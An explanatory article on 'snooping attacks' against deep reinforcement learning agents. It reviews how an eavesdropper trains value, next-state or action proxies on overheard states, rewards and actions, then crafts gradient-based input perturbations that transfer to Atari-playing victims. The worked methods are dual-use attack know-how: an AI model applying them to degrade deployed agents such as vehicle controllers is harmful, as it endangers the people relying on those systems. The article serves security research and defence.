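# Snooping attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents without querying the victim

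## What does a snooping attacker see, and what is it denied?

In a snooping attack, the attacker tries to make a trained reinforcement learning agent fail by slightly altering its input, knowing only what it has learned by eavesdropping on the agent at work. The attacker has no copy of the agent's neural network, cannot send the agent test inputs and cannot practise on the agent's task. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) defined this kind of attack in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on agents that play Atari video games. A peer-reviewed version with the same title appeared at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2020).

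### The agent and its environment

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error in an environment, which may be a game, a simulator or a physical setting. At each time step t, the agent receives a state sₜ and picks an action aₜ. It then receives a reward rₜ₊₁, a number that scores the step, and the next state sₜ₊₁. In Pong, the actions are joystick moves and the reward is a point won or lost. The state is a short run of screen frames, because a single frame would not show which way the ball is moving. Inkawhich and colleagues shrank each frame to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels and stacked the last four, so each state in their experiments is a list of 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1.

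This set-up is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π. Training looks for a policy with a high return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

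rₜ₊₁ + γ·rₜ₊₂ + γ²·rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a point earned on the third step from now adds 0.9² = 0.81 to the return. The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a in that state and then follows its policy.

In deep reinforcement learning a neural network does the estimating, and the Atari experiments trained networks in two ways. DQN (deep Q-network) trains the network to estimate Q(s, a) for every action by shrinking the gap between Q(s, a) and r + γ·max Q(s′, a′). The agent then plays the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains the network to output action probabilities directly, and raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO with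 a clipped training objective, which removes the incentive for an update to move the policy far from where it was.

Snooping attacks come after all this. The victim has finished training, its parameters stay fixed, and the attacker interferes only with what it receives.

### Small changes to the input

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a network's input, computed to make the network err. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that such changes work because networks behave too much like linear functions. A linear unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds the results. If the weights have average size m, and every input is shifted by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by ε·m·n. The effect therefore increases with the number of inputs, even though no input moves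 by more than ε. With the 28,224 inputs of an Atari state, an average weight size of 0.01 and a shift of 0.03, the sum grows by about 8.5. Random noise of the same size has no such effect on average, because its positive and negative contributions tend to cancel.

A deep network is not linear, but the fast gradient method treats it as if it were, close to the current input x. The method needs a loss J(x, y), a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the answer y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each input, the direction and the rate at which changing it raises the loss. The attacker takes one step that way. If the rule is that no input may change by more than ε (the L∞ norm), the step is

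x* = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ).

If the rule limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to ε (the L2 norm), it is

x* = x + ε·∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₂.

Suppose an input has two numbers, x = (0.40, 0.60), with gradient (2, −1) and ε = 0.03. The sign version ignores the sizes in the gradient, so it adds 0.03 to the first number and subtracts 0.03 from the second, giving (0.43, 0.57). The L2 version keeps the proportions, so the first number changes twice as much as the second because the loss is twice as sensitive to it. The gradient has length √5 ≈ 2.236, so the step is 0.03 × (0.894, −0.447), giving about (0.427, 0.587).

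The same ε allows a larger total change under L∞ than under L2. In the example, the sign step has Euclidean length 0.03 × √2 ≈ 0.042, which is more than the L2 budget allows. With 28,224 inputs, the factor is 168 instead of √2. This is why Inkawhich and colleagues illustrate their attack on Pong with ε = 0.03 under L∞ (about 8 grey levels out of 255) and ε = 2.4 under L2. Spread evenly over the state, 2.4 comes to about 0.014 per pixel, so by that measure the L2 attack is smaller. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) multiplies the L2 step by the square root of the number of inputs, so its ε under that norm is not comparable with the one in the snooping experiments.

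The recipe so far leaves y undefined. An image classifier has a correct label for each picture, but nobody labels Pong frames with the correct joystick move. Huang and colleagues assumed that a trained policy plays well and used its preferred action as y, so raising the loss pushes the network away from that action. DQN takes the top-scoring action, so a tiny change in the input usually leaves that choice unchanged, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. For DQN, they therefore turned the action values into probabilities before computing the loss. Inkawhich and colleagues also treat a model's own output as the correct label.

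Huang and colleagues tested the method with full access to the victim, on four Atari games and three training algorithms. In many cases, a perturbation of ε = 0.001 under L∞ cut the score by half or more. A change that small disappears when the image is converted back to 8 bits per pixel, so an attacker tampering with an ordinary 8-bit video feed could not deliver it. The result is therefore better evidence that the networks are fragile than that the attack is practical.

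The snooping experiments also include a version with several steps, the momentum iterative method. At each step, it updates a running direction g as gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇ₓJ/‖∇ₓJ‖₁ and moves along g instead of the latest gradient. Here t counts the steps of the attack on one input, and μ sets how much of the old direction is kept.

### Where the gradient comes from

To compute ∇ₓJ exactly, an attacker needs the network's parameters. Without them it can estimate the gradient from outside, by nudging one input up and down, comparing the outputs, and going on to the next input. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the price at 2n evaluations for n inputs, which for one Atari state would be 56,448. (They propose a sampling scheme to bring that down.)

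An attacker can instead compute the perturbation on another network and hope that it also works on the victim, which is called transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues discuss the finding that one adversarial example often fools models with different architectures and training data, and Huang and colleagues showed that the same holds for policies. They trained other agents on the same game and used those agents' gradients against the victim. The attack still lowered scores in most games, but less than with the victim's own gradient, and least when the other agent was trained with a different algorithm. More recently, the methods tested in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) were still all weaker when the gradients came from a substitute.

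A surrogate agent is an agent trained for this purpose in the victim's own environment. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that it is "rather unrealistic" to assume an attacker has unlimited access to that environment, and that the problem is worse in reinforcement learning than in image classification. Someone attacking a classifier can collect a similar set of images. A reinforcement learning agent's data come from an environment in which each state depends on the previous state and the agent's action, so there is no fixed dataset to copy.

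The attacker cannot train a surrogate agent without access to the environment, or estimate the victim's gradient without querying it. Apart from using random noise, the attacker in these experiments can only craft attacks on a proxy model and transfer them to the victim. A proxy model is a network trained on recorded signals to do a related task, such as predicting the victim's next action.

### Four levels of eavesdropping

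The example in the 2019 study is a vehicle that sends camera images over a wireless network to a server, where the trained agent uses them to decide what to do. The commands travel back over a separate channel, and rewards might come from any of several sources. Some of these channels may be private or encrypted, so an eavesdropper could easily get one signal and miss the others.

Inkawhich and colleagues define four threat models, named after the signals the attacker sees. All four include states, because the attacker needs access to the state to alter it.

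In S, the attacker sees only the stream of states, which for Pong means video frames of the game. It does not see rewards, so it cannot tell from what it observes whether a ball getting past the paddle is good or bad. It does not see actions either, so it cannot tell which changes on the screen the agent caused or how many actions the agent has to choose from.

In SR, the attacker also sees the rewards, so it can tell good stretches of play from bad ones and estimate how promising a given state is. It still does not know which actions the agent took.

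SA adds the victim's actions instead, so the attacker records each state with the action the victim took in response. These pairs are the most direct evidence about the policy that an eavesdropper can get, but the attacker still doesn't know the victim's goal.

The SRA attacker sees all the signals, but even it cannot inspect the victim's network, query the victim or practise in the environment.

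These definitions restrict only the signals an attacker can see. A person watching a Pong screen knows what the players are trying to do and could in principle use that knowledge in the attack, but the threat models leave it out. The assumption that an attacker can see rewards is also somewhat doubtful. An agent whose parameters no longer change does not need its reward in order to act, and a deployed system may never transmit one. SR and SRA therefore fit systems that still compute rewards during use, while S and SA require only signals that the vehicle in the example must send anyway.

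### A query and an overheard answer

Much of the literature on black-box attacks (those without access to the network's parameters) assumes that the attacker queries the model rather than eavesdropping on it. In the usual setup, as *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) describes it, the model sits behind a web service and acts as an oracle. The attacker submits inputs, reads the predictions, and tries to limit the number of paid requests. Querying in this sense means both choosing the input and using the response to build or refine the attack.

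A snooping attacker cannot choose the victim's inputs. An attacker with query access could submit a Pong frame, submit it again with the ball one pixel lower, and see whether the action changes. A snooping attacker has to wait for the game to produce such frames. It may also learn less from each one. The imitation attack by Xiao and colleagues, which they class as needing query access, trains a copy of the victim on the victim's full list of action values. The SA attacker sees only the chosen action, not how close the second-best action was.

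Query-based attacks can require many queries. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), though designed to be efficient, used 800,000 victim queries and 160,000 interactions with the environment to prepare an attack on simulated robots. The attack then ran without further queries.

An attack that doesn't query the victim is not necessarily a snooping attack. Xiao and colleagues list the surrogate-agent attack as needing no queries, but add that it requires the original training environment. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, count any evaluation of the victim's policy during preparation or search as a query, and their own attack uses none by that strict definition. But it trains a model for two rounds of 6,000 steps in an environment matched to the victim's task, which a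 snooping attacker could not do.

The table compares the attackers. "Not needed" marks access that the basic form of the attack can do without.

| Attacker | Victim's parameters | Queries | Environment | States | Victim's actions | Rewards | Power to alter input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Query-based | No | Yes | In some attacks | Yes | Yes, as responses | In some attacks | Yes |
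| Surrogate-agent | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not needed | From its own practice | Yes |
| Snooping, S | No | No | No | Overheard | No | No | Yes |
| Snooping, SR | No | No | No | Overheard | No | Overheard | Yes |
| Snooping, SA | No | No | No | Overheard | Overheard | No | Yes |
| Snooping, SRA | No | No | No | Overheard | Overheard | Overheard | Yes |

### The power to alter the input

The last column is the same in every row. "No queries" limits what the attacker can learn, but the attacker can still change what the victim receives. Once the attack begins, the victim computes an action from a frame that the attacker has edited. This closely resembles a query, but it does not count as one as long as the attacker does not use the resulting action. An SA attacker that kept observing the victim's actions and used them to adjust its perturbations would be querying the victim.

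The attacker must sit between the camera and the agent, read each frame, compute a change and pass the altered frame on before the agent acts. This changes the agent's picture of the ball without moving the ball itself. Inkawhich and colleagues make the strong assumption that the attacker can do all this, as does other work on such attacks, and they do not test it in their Atari experiments. Xiao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put malicious software in the program that processes the camera's images, or interfere with the wireless link between a robot and its computer. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025), a study of teams of agents, compares an attacker that can read and alter observations to a man in the middle of a communication line. It also considers a weaker attacker that alters observations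 without reading them, much as someone might spoof a GPS signal. That attacker has less information than even the S attacker, which sees the frame it is about to change.

The snooping attacker knows little about the agent but can rewrite every frame it sees. An attacker with that much control could also blank the screen, which requires no gradients. The budget ε rules this out, on the assumption that such a crude change would attract attention. The threat models are most relevant where the attacker wants the agent to fail while its video feed still looks normal.

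## How can recorded signals stand in for the victim's network?

Inkawhich and colleagues train a proxy model on the recorded signals to get a gradient for the attack. The proxy takes the same input as the victim, so its gradient has one number for each pixel the attacker might change. Its output depends on which signals the attacker recorded, and can be quite different from the victim's.

| Proxy | Name in the 2019 study | Signals it needs | Output | Training loss |
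|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value proxy | Assessor | States, rewards | One number, the expected return | Huber |
| Next-state proxy | Psychic | States | The next frame | Squared error |
| Action proxy | Imitator | States, actions | A probability for each action | Cross-entropy |

An SRA attacker can train any of them.

### From rewards to values

The value proxy is the least obvious of these, because it never sees an action and yet the attacker uses it to change one.

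The attacker records every state and the reward that follows it until the episode ends. Single rewards make poor labels: in Pong almost every step has a reward of 0, and a point arrives long after the shot that won it. So once the episode is over, the attacker goes back and labels each state with its return. This is easiest to do backwards, because each return is the next reward plus γ times the return one step later:

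Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ·Gₜ₊₁.

Take an episode of three steps with rewards 0, 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9. The last state gets the label 1, the one before it gets 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the first gets 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. (The attacker has to choose γ itself, since the recording doesn't reveal the discount factor used in the victim's training.)

Inkawhich and colleagues then standardise the returns by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Here the mean is 0.903 and the standard deviation is 0.078, so returns of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 become labels of −1.20, −0.04 and 1.25. This keeps the labels in a similar range whether a game awards single points or hundreds. Standardising doesn't change the attack as long as the same mean and standard deviation are used for all the data. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the gradient, and dividing by a positive number changes only its length, which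 doesn't affect the fast gradient step.

The proxy that learns these labels is a small convolutional network from the first DQN work of 2013, with the final layer reduced to a single output. Inkawhich and colleagues gave it a different architecture from the victim's because a snooping attacker would not know the victim's design.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the Huber loss. With e = V(s) − G as the error for one state, the loss is

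L(e) = ½e² if |e| ≤ 1, and |e| − ½ otherwise.

An error of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.125. An error of 3 gives a loss of 2.5, where half the squared error would be 4.5. The slope of the loss never exceeds 1, so a single extreme return cannot dominate a training step. This is useful because returns are noisy. Two almost identical Pong frames may come from rallies that ended in opposite ways, and the training data pairs each frame with only one outcome. The network can approximate the expected return only by averaging over similar states. Inkawhich and colleagues say exact values are hard to predict because rewards are sparse and variable.

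The finished proxy estimates V(s) under the victim's own policy. A DQN victim computes nearly the same number, since the value of a state is its highest action value. The proxy is less closely tied to a PPO victim, which can choose actions without using a value estimate. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that a policy trained to maximise return has implicitly learned to judge states, but they overstate the case when they say that the features behind the value "must correspond to the features used by the agent itself".

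### A label for an unfinished game

During the attack, the attacker keeps the proxy's weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the pixels. This requires a label y for the current frame, which cannot be the true return because the episode is still running.

For a classifier, the model's own top choice serves as the label. The same idea fails for a model that outputs a number. Let v₀ be the proxy's estimate for the current frame, and suppose the attacker sets y = v₀. Near that frame the Huber loss is ½(V(x) − v₀)², and its gradient is

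(V(x) − v₀)·∇V(x).

At the current frame V(x) equals v₀, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction to move in. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore add a small constant c to the label, in their words "to avoid computing a loss of zero". With y = v₀ + c, the gradient at the current frame is

∇ₓJ = (v₀ − v₀ − c)·∇V(x) = −c·∇V(x).

The size of c doesn't matter, because the fast gradient step discards the length of the gradient. (If c is above 1, the linear part of the Huber loss applies and the gradient is −∇V(x), which has the same direction.) But the sign of c matters a great deal. When c is positive, the label sits slightly above the estimate, so the way to increase the error is to lower the estimate. The two versions of the step become

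x* = x − ε·sign(∇V(x)) under L∞,

x* = x − ε·∇V(x)/‖∇V(x)‖₂ under L2.

The attack thus lowers the proxy's estimate of the state's value, while a negative c would raise it. Although c is there to avoid a zero, its sign also determines the attack's goal.

The attacker also has to treat the label y as a constant when differentiating. If its software treated y as a function of the pixels through v₀, the two estimates would cancel, the loss would be ½c² for every input, and the gradient would again be zero.

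### Why a worse-looking state need not change the action

The victim chooses by comparing actions, so a change that makes every action look worse by the same amount does not change its choice. This can happen even when the value proxy is perfect, as a small example shows.

Suppose a DQN victim receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has two actions with the values

Q₁ = 5x₁ + x₂ and Q₂ = 5x₁ − x₂.

The first input might measure how safe the agent's position is, which helps equally whichever action it takes. The second determines the victim's choice, which is action 1 when x₂ is positive and action 2 when it is negative. The value is V = max(Q₁, Q₂). At x = (1, 0.02), Q₁ is 5.02 and Q₂ is 4.98, so V equals Q₁ and its gradient is (5, 1). The attacker steps against that gradient with ε = 0.03.

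| Input | x₁ | x₂ | Q₁ | Q₂ | Victim's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1 | 0.02 | 5.02 | 4.98 | Action 1 |
| After the sign-based step (L∞) | 0.97 | −0.01 | 4.84 | 4.86 | Action 2 |
| After the L2 step | 0.9706 | 0.0141 | 4.867 | 4.839 | Action 1 |

Both steps lower the value by about 0.15, but only the sign-based step changes the action. The L2 step is proportional to the gradient, so it mostly changes x₁, which doesn't affect the choice of action. It moves x₂ by only 0.006, and ε would have to exceed 0.102 to change the action. The sign-based step moves x₂ by the full 0.03, even though the value is five times less sensitive to x₂ than to x₁.

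The sign-based step can also fail. Suppose the second action value is instead Q₂ = 5x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.08. At the starting point, the action values are still 5.02 and 4.98, and the gradient of V is still (5, 1). The value proxy therefore supplies the same information as before, and the attacker takes the same step to (0.97, −0.01). There, Q₁ is 4.84 and Q₂ is 4.74, so the attacker has used its whole budget and increased the lead of action 1, the correct action, from 0.04 to 0.10.

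An attack through the value proxy therefore relies on the assumption that the same pixels determine both how good a state is and which action is best in it. This is plausible in Pong when the ball is close, because the gap between ball and paddle determines both how likely the agent is to lose the point and which way it should move. It is less plausible for pixels that predict future reward regardless of the agent's next action.

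### Predicting the next frame

An S attacker has neither rewards nor actions, but it can train a network to predict the next frame from the current state, because the recording contains the answer. Earlier work had predicted Atari frames from the current state and the action together, by minimising the squared difference between the predicted and the real picture. Inkawhich and colleagues leave the action out. (Their attack-timing method puts it back in.)

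Without the action, the best prediction under squared error is an average. Each action leads to some next frame, and the proxy learns to weight these frames by how often the victim takes each action in that state:

f(sₜ) ≈ Σₐ π(a | sₜ)·E[sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, a].

A recording that contains no actions can still reveal the victim's policy, because the victim's actions affect the next state. Suppose that in some Breakout state the victim moves its paddle right 80% of the time and left 20% of the time, and that the two resulting positions don't overlap. On a black background, a perfect next-state proxy would output an image with the paddle at 80% brightness on the right and 20% on the left. If the victim always moves right, the image would show one fully bright paddle on the right. In either case, to predict the image, the proxy has to predict what the victim will do from the same pixels the victim uses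 to decide.

Several things blur this signal. Objects that the victim doesn't control also move, such as the fish in Seaquest or the opponent's paddle in Pong. The squared error weights all pixels equally, so the proxy must learn to track those objects too, and they affect its gradient. Some actions have no visible effect. For example, a paddle already against the wall looks the same whether the victim pushes towards the wall or does nothing. Where the game is random, the proxy averages over the possible outcomes. Inkawhich and colleagues consider Breakout the cleanest of their games in this respect because nothing in it moves at random or under another player's control, and they use this to explain why the next-state proxy did comparatively well there.

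The next-state proxy outputs numbers, so it needs the label constant as well, and the constant has an odd effect here. Let fⱼ be the predicted brightness of pixel j. If the attacker adds the same c to each of the 84 × 84 = 7,056 predicted pixels, the gradient of half the squared error is

∇ₓJ = −c·Σⱼ ∇fⱼ(x).

For positive c, the perturbation darkens the predicted frame as a whole. The attacker wants to find changes that move the predicted paddle, but such movement contributes nothing to this gradient because it dims some pixels and brightens just as many others, leaving the total brightness unchanged. Changes that make a bright ball or paddle fade from the prediction do contribute.

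That fits what Inkawhich and colleagues observe in their pictures of perturbations on a Pong frame. The next-state proxy's perturbation is noticeably strong around the ball and the paddles, but more spread out than the other proxies' perturbations. The still background may account for some of the spread, since the proxy also has to reproduce it and every reproduced pixel adds to the sum.

### Predicting the action

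The action proxy is simpler. It uses the same network as the value proxy, but with one output per action, and a softmax turns these outputs into probabilities. The attacker trains it like an image classifier, on recorded pairs of state and action, with the cross-entropy loss −log p(a), where p(a) is the probability the proxy assigns to the victim's action a. The loss is 0.105 if that probability is 0.9 and 2.303 if it is 0.1.

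The attack uses the proxy's top action as the label. The loss is then above zero without any added constant, because the proxy's probability for that action is never exactly 1. The attacker wants to lower the top action's score relative to the others, and raising the loss does this.

In the example with two inputs, suppose the action proxy has learned scores equal to Q₁ and Q₂. Their difference is 2x₂, which doesn't depend on x₁, so the L2 step changes only x₂. The altered input is (1, −0.01), the action values are 4.99 and 5.01, and the victim switches to action 2. The value falls only from 5.02 to 5.01. With the same budget, the L2 step from the value proxy cut the value by 0.15 but left the action unchanged.

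A real action proxy is less exact than this because the recording contains only the victim's choices. Many different score functions fit those choices, and their gradients can differ. Even so, the action proxy was the most effective of the proxies in the Atari experiments.

Inkawhich and colleagues note that for continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the proxy would output the action itself as a number. By their rule for such outputs, the proxy would need a label constant too, whose sign would determine which way the attack pushes the steering.

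### Why a different task might give a useful gradient

Only the action proxy learns something close to the victim's own task. Inkawhich and colleagues propose that this closeness is unnecessary. Their hypothesis is that a network trained on a related task will pick out and use the input's features much as the victim does, so that the gradients of the two losses have a similar shape. They write the ideal proxy M for a victim T as the one that minimises

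(1/N) Σᵢ ‖∇ₓJ_M(xᵢ, yᵢ) − k·∇ₓJ_T(xᵢ, zᵢ)‖.

The sum runs over N inputs. For each input xᵢ, yᵢ is the proxy's label and zᵢ is the action that counts as correct for the victim. The unknown constant k allows the two gradients to differ in length. (It has to be positive, since with a negative k the attack would help the victim.)

They call this objective intractable, and the attacker cannot train on it because it contains the victim's gradient. The attacker can instead train on a task that seems related and hope that the resulting gradients match the victim's.

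Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, give a version of the same idea that a researcher with access to both models can measure. Write g for the gradient of the victim's loss and ĝ for the gradient of the substitute's. To a first approximation, a small change δ raises the victim's loss by δ·g. The L2 step computed on the substitute is δ = ε·ĝ/‖ĝ‖₂, whereas the best possible L2 step raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂. Dividing one by the other gives

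R = ĝ·g / (‖ĝ‖₂‖g‖₂),

which is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A cosine of 1 means that the substitute is as good as the victim's own network, and a cosine of 0 means that the step has no first-order effect. In the example with two inputs, the cosine between the value attack and the victim's action loss is 1/√26 ≈ 0.20. That is why the L2 step achieved only about a fifth of the movement in x₂ that it could have had.

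The same reasoning gives a different measure for the sign-based step:

R∞ = Σᵢ sign(ĝᵢ)·gᵢ / Σᵢ |gᵢ|.

R∞ weights each pixel by the size of the victim's gradient there, then subtracts the share of the weight on which the signs disagree from the share on which they agree. If the signs agree on 60% of the weight, the step does 20% of the possible damage. In the original example R∞ is 1, because the victim's action loss depends only on x₂ and the proxy has the correct sign there. In the altered example it is −1. A proxy for sign-based attacks therefore needs only the right signs on the pixels that affect the victim's action loss, and can be badly wrong about their relative importance.

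Demontis and colleagues tested query-free attacks on image and malware classifiers. In one experiment, they trained victims on 5,900 images of the digits 8 and 9 and substitutes on 5,900 others. Across their experiments, attacks transferred better when the substitute's gradients aligned more closely with the victim's. But the size of the victim's gradient also limits the damage from any substitute, however well aligned, and simpler substitutes usually worked better because their loss varied less from one training set to another. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they call similar use of features the only necessary condition for transfer.

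They contrast their hypothesis with the view that transfer depends on similar decision boundaries. A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a model's answer switches. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how far apart these boundaries lie for several kinds of classifier. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were closer to each other than to the data, so a perturbation that overshot one boundary usually crossed the other. In one test on handwritten digits, the first model's boundary was on average 1.64 from the input in the direction of the attack, and the two models' boundaries were 0.63 apart. The perturbation had a length of 5.

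The value proxy outputs a single number and never chooses between answers, so it has no decision boundary that could resemble the victim's. The next-state proxy has none either. If attacks computed on these proxies work, then the proxy and the victim don't need similar decision boundaries.

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) proves that an adversarial example transfers exactly when the original and altered inputs lie on different sides of one of the target's boundaries. In the first version of the two-input example, the victim's boundary is the line x₂ = 0, and the sign-based step crosses it even though the attacker used only the gradient of V. An attacker can find a direction that crosses the victim's boundary by using a similar boundary or a similar gradient. The paper also recounts an objection from earlier studies, which found that attacks can transfer better from one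 model to another than in the opposite direction. Similarity alone cannot explain this difference because it is symmetrical.

It is harder to establish whether a related task produces similar gradients. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) provide the closest theoretical support in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*. They compare models with different numbers of outputs by measuring how closely one model's gradients can match the other's after the best linear recombination of its outputs. They prove that this distance is tied to how well attacks transfer and, under assumptions about smoothness, to how useful one model's outputs are for learning the other's task. So tasks that share learned features should also share weaknesses.

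Their experiments show a looser connection between how well a network retrains and how vulnerable it is to transferred attacks. They took five networks trained on one set of photographs and retrained each for a second set. They also computed attacks on a model trained on the second set and tested them on the original five networks. The network that retrained best reached 78% accuracy, and the transferred attacks did 61% as much damage to it as attacks computed on the network itself. The one that retrained worst reached 28%, and the transferred attacks did 35% as much damage. But two networks in between, with accuracies of 46% and 55%, were slightly less vulnerable to the transferred attacks than the worst one.

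The theory also allows a choice of how to weight the next-state proxy's 7,056 outputs. Some weighting might reproduce the victim's gradient quite well, but the snooping attacker has no way to find it, and the label constant weights every pixel equally.

Tramèr and colleagues give the clearest evidence that attacks can fail to transfer even between models that do the same task on the same images. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels so that the pair had opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. A linear model cannot use this pattern, but a quadratic model can use it to tell the digits apart perfectly. Both models remained easy to fool, but neither model's perturbations worked on the other. Training a proxy on a related task therefore does not guarantee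 that its attacks will transfer to the victim. A value proxy, for example, may find a shortcut to the return that the victim never uses.

In more recent work on image models, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that attacks transferred weakly between models with the same architecture when only one had been hardened against attacks, and more strongly between hardened models with different architectures. Their measurements linked transfer to how closely the models' sensitivity to the input aligned. They also warn that a large perturbation can hurt many models simply by distorting the image, so a successful attack does not prove that gradients align. In all these cases the models did the same job, which leaves open whether models trained on related tasks have similar gradients.

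A proxy and its victim certainly share the same input, so a changed pixel is the same change for both, but their networks can arrange internal features quite differently. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks on image classifiers transferred when they altered the image, but mostly failed when they altered the numbers inside the network. The match between gradients may also hold only near the unaltered frame. According to *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023), the gradients of a substitute and its target can drift further apart as an attack takes more steps.

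For the Atari proxies, the direct evidence on features consists of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a frame that most affect a network's output. Inkawhich and colleagues give an example from Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine among fish and divers. A surrogate agent trained in the game itself had a map very similar to the victim's. Among the proxies, the action proxy had the map closest to the victim's. The value proxy gave less weight to the submarine and more to the objects around it, which could bring future reward. The next-state proxy responded to whatever moved, including some things that matter to the victim.

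This agrees with the hypothesis, but it is only one example, which the researchers describe as representative, and they judged the similarity by eye. Saliency maps also show where a network is sensitive but not in which direction. In the example with two inputs, altering Q₂ leaves a saliency map of V unchanged, yet the same perturbation now reinforces the victim's action instead of changing it. Inkawhich and colleagues had both the victims and the proxies, so they could have tested the hypothesis directly by computing the cosine between the victim and proxy gradients on each frame, but the study reports no such measurement.

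## How far do the attacks lower the victim's score, and do they beat random noise?

Inkawhich and colleagues tested whether perturbations computed from a proxy's gradient make the victim play worse, using DQN and PPO agents in four Atari games: Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. (Their 2020 conference version reports the same experiments.) Before they could measure the attacks, they found that faint random noise was enough to make their agents play badly.

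### Hardening the victims against noise

Inkawhich and colleagues added uniform noise, which changes each pixel's value by a random amount within a fixed range, and averaged the score over ten episodes at each noise level. Even a little noise made agents trained in the ordinary way score much lower. The researchers attribute this to the training data. Photographs contain sensor noise, changes of light and partly hidden objects, but Atari frames have none of this variation, so an agent trained only on clean frames can overfit to them.

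Comparing the victim's scores with and without an attack doesn't show whether the attack beats random noise. Suppose a Pong agent wins by 20 points on clean frames and loses by 15 under attack. If random noise of the same size also makes it lose by 15, the attacker has gained nothing from the recording.

They therefore trained the victims with uniform noise on the input and attacked only these agents. The training made the agents more robust to noise, and they played about as well as before on clean frames. If a perturbation still lowers such an agent's score, the cause is more likely to be the perturbation's direction than its mere presence.

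Uniform noise is a good control, but it is smaller than the attack it is compared with. Over n pixels, the sign-based step has a Euclidean length of ε√n. Uniform noise between −ε and ε has a mean square of ε²/3 per pixel, so its length is about ε√(n/3), or 58% of the attack's. For an Atari state with ε = 0.03, the lengths are 5.0 for the attack and 2.9 for the noise. An agent might therefore tolerate the uniform noise but fail under undirected noise as large as the attack. Random-sign noise, which moves every pixel up or down by exactly ε, would match the attack in both maximum per-pixel change and Euclidean length, but Inkawhich and colleagues describe only uniform noise.

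### Scores under attack

The attacker altered the victim's input at every time step of an attack. Inkawhich and colleagues tested the one-step fast gradient method and the momentum iterative method on both kinds of victim in each game, under the L∞ and L2 norms, with five values of ε and ten episodes per point.

Inkawhich and colleagues also drew two reference levels. The first is the score of a policy that picks its actions at random. A victim at that level has lost all the benefit of seeing the game, and one that keeps repeating a bad action can score even lower. The second is the victim's score under an attack that uses a surrogate agent of the same design, following Huang and colleagues. Inkawhich and colleagues call this attack an upper bound, but it bounds only attackers who lack the victim's parameters. They report no attack with the victim's own gradient, which would show how much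 damage is possible at a given ε.

The paper reports scores only as curves, so its results support a ranking of the attacks better than an exact figure for any one drop in score. The action proxy ranked first and lowered the victim's score about as much as the surrogate agent did in all four games. The value proxy generally needed a larger ε to lower the score as much. The next-state proxy was generally weaker than the action proxy and the surrogate agent, except in Breakout, where it roughly matched them.

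The action proxy result matters most for security. An attacker that had only watched the victim play did about as well as one that could train in the victim's environment without limit. Inkawhich and colleagues say this is because the action proxy models the victim's policy most directly.

The gradient cosine R from the previous section can help explain why one proxy needs a larger ε than another. With an L2 step, a proxy with half the cosine needs twice the ε to do the same damage. The horizontal distance between two curves is therefore a rough measure of how much worse one proxy's gradients are, as long as the perturbation is small and a higher loss actually lowers the victim's score.

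Inkawhich and colleagues think the value proxy did worse because returns are hard to predict, and Tramèr and colleagues had found that more accurate models produce more transferable attacks. But better learning would not fix the value proxy's other weakness, which is that making a state look worse need not change the victim's action. Training the value proxy on more recordings should let it catch up with the action proxy if the main problem is prediction error, but not if the main problem is what it is trained to predict. The published results do not show which explanation is right.

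The Breakout result also has more than one possible explanation. The researchers suggest that it arises because nothing in the game moves at random or under another player's control. This is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result in one game. Another possibility is that even a weak attack may push the score close to its minimum, because the player has only a few lives and loses one with every missed ball. Attacks of different strength would then look alike because none could lower the score much further. A comparison is informative only at values of ε where the victim still plays reasonably well.

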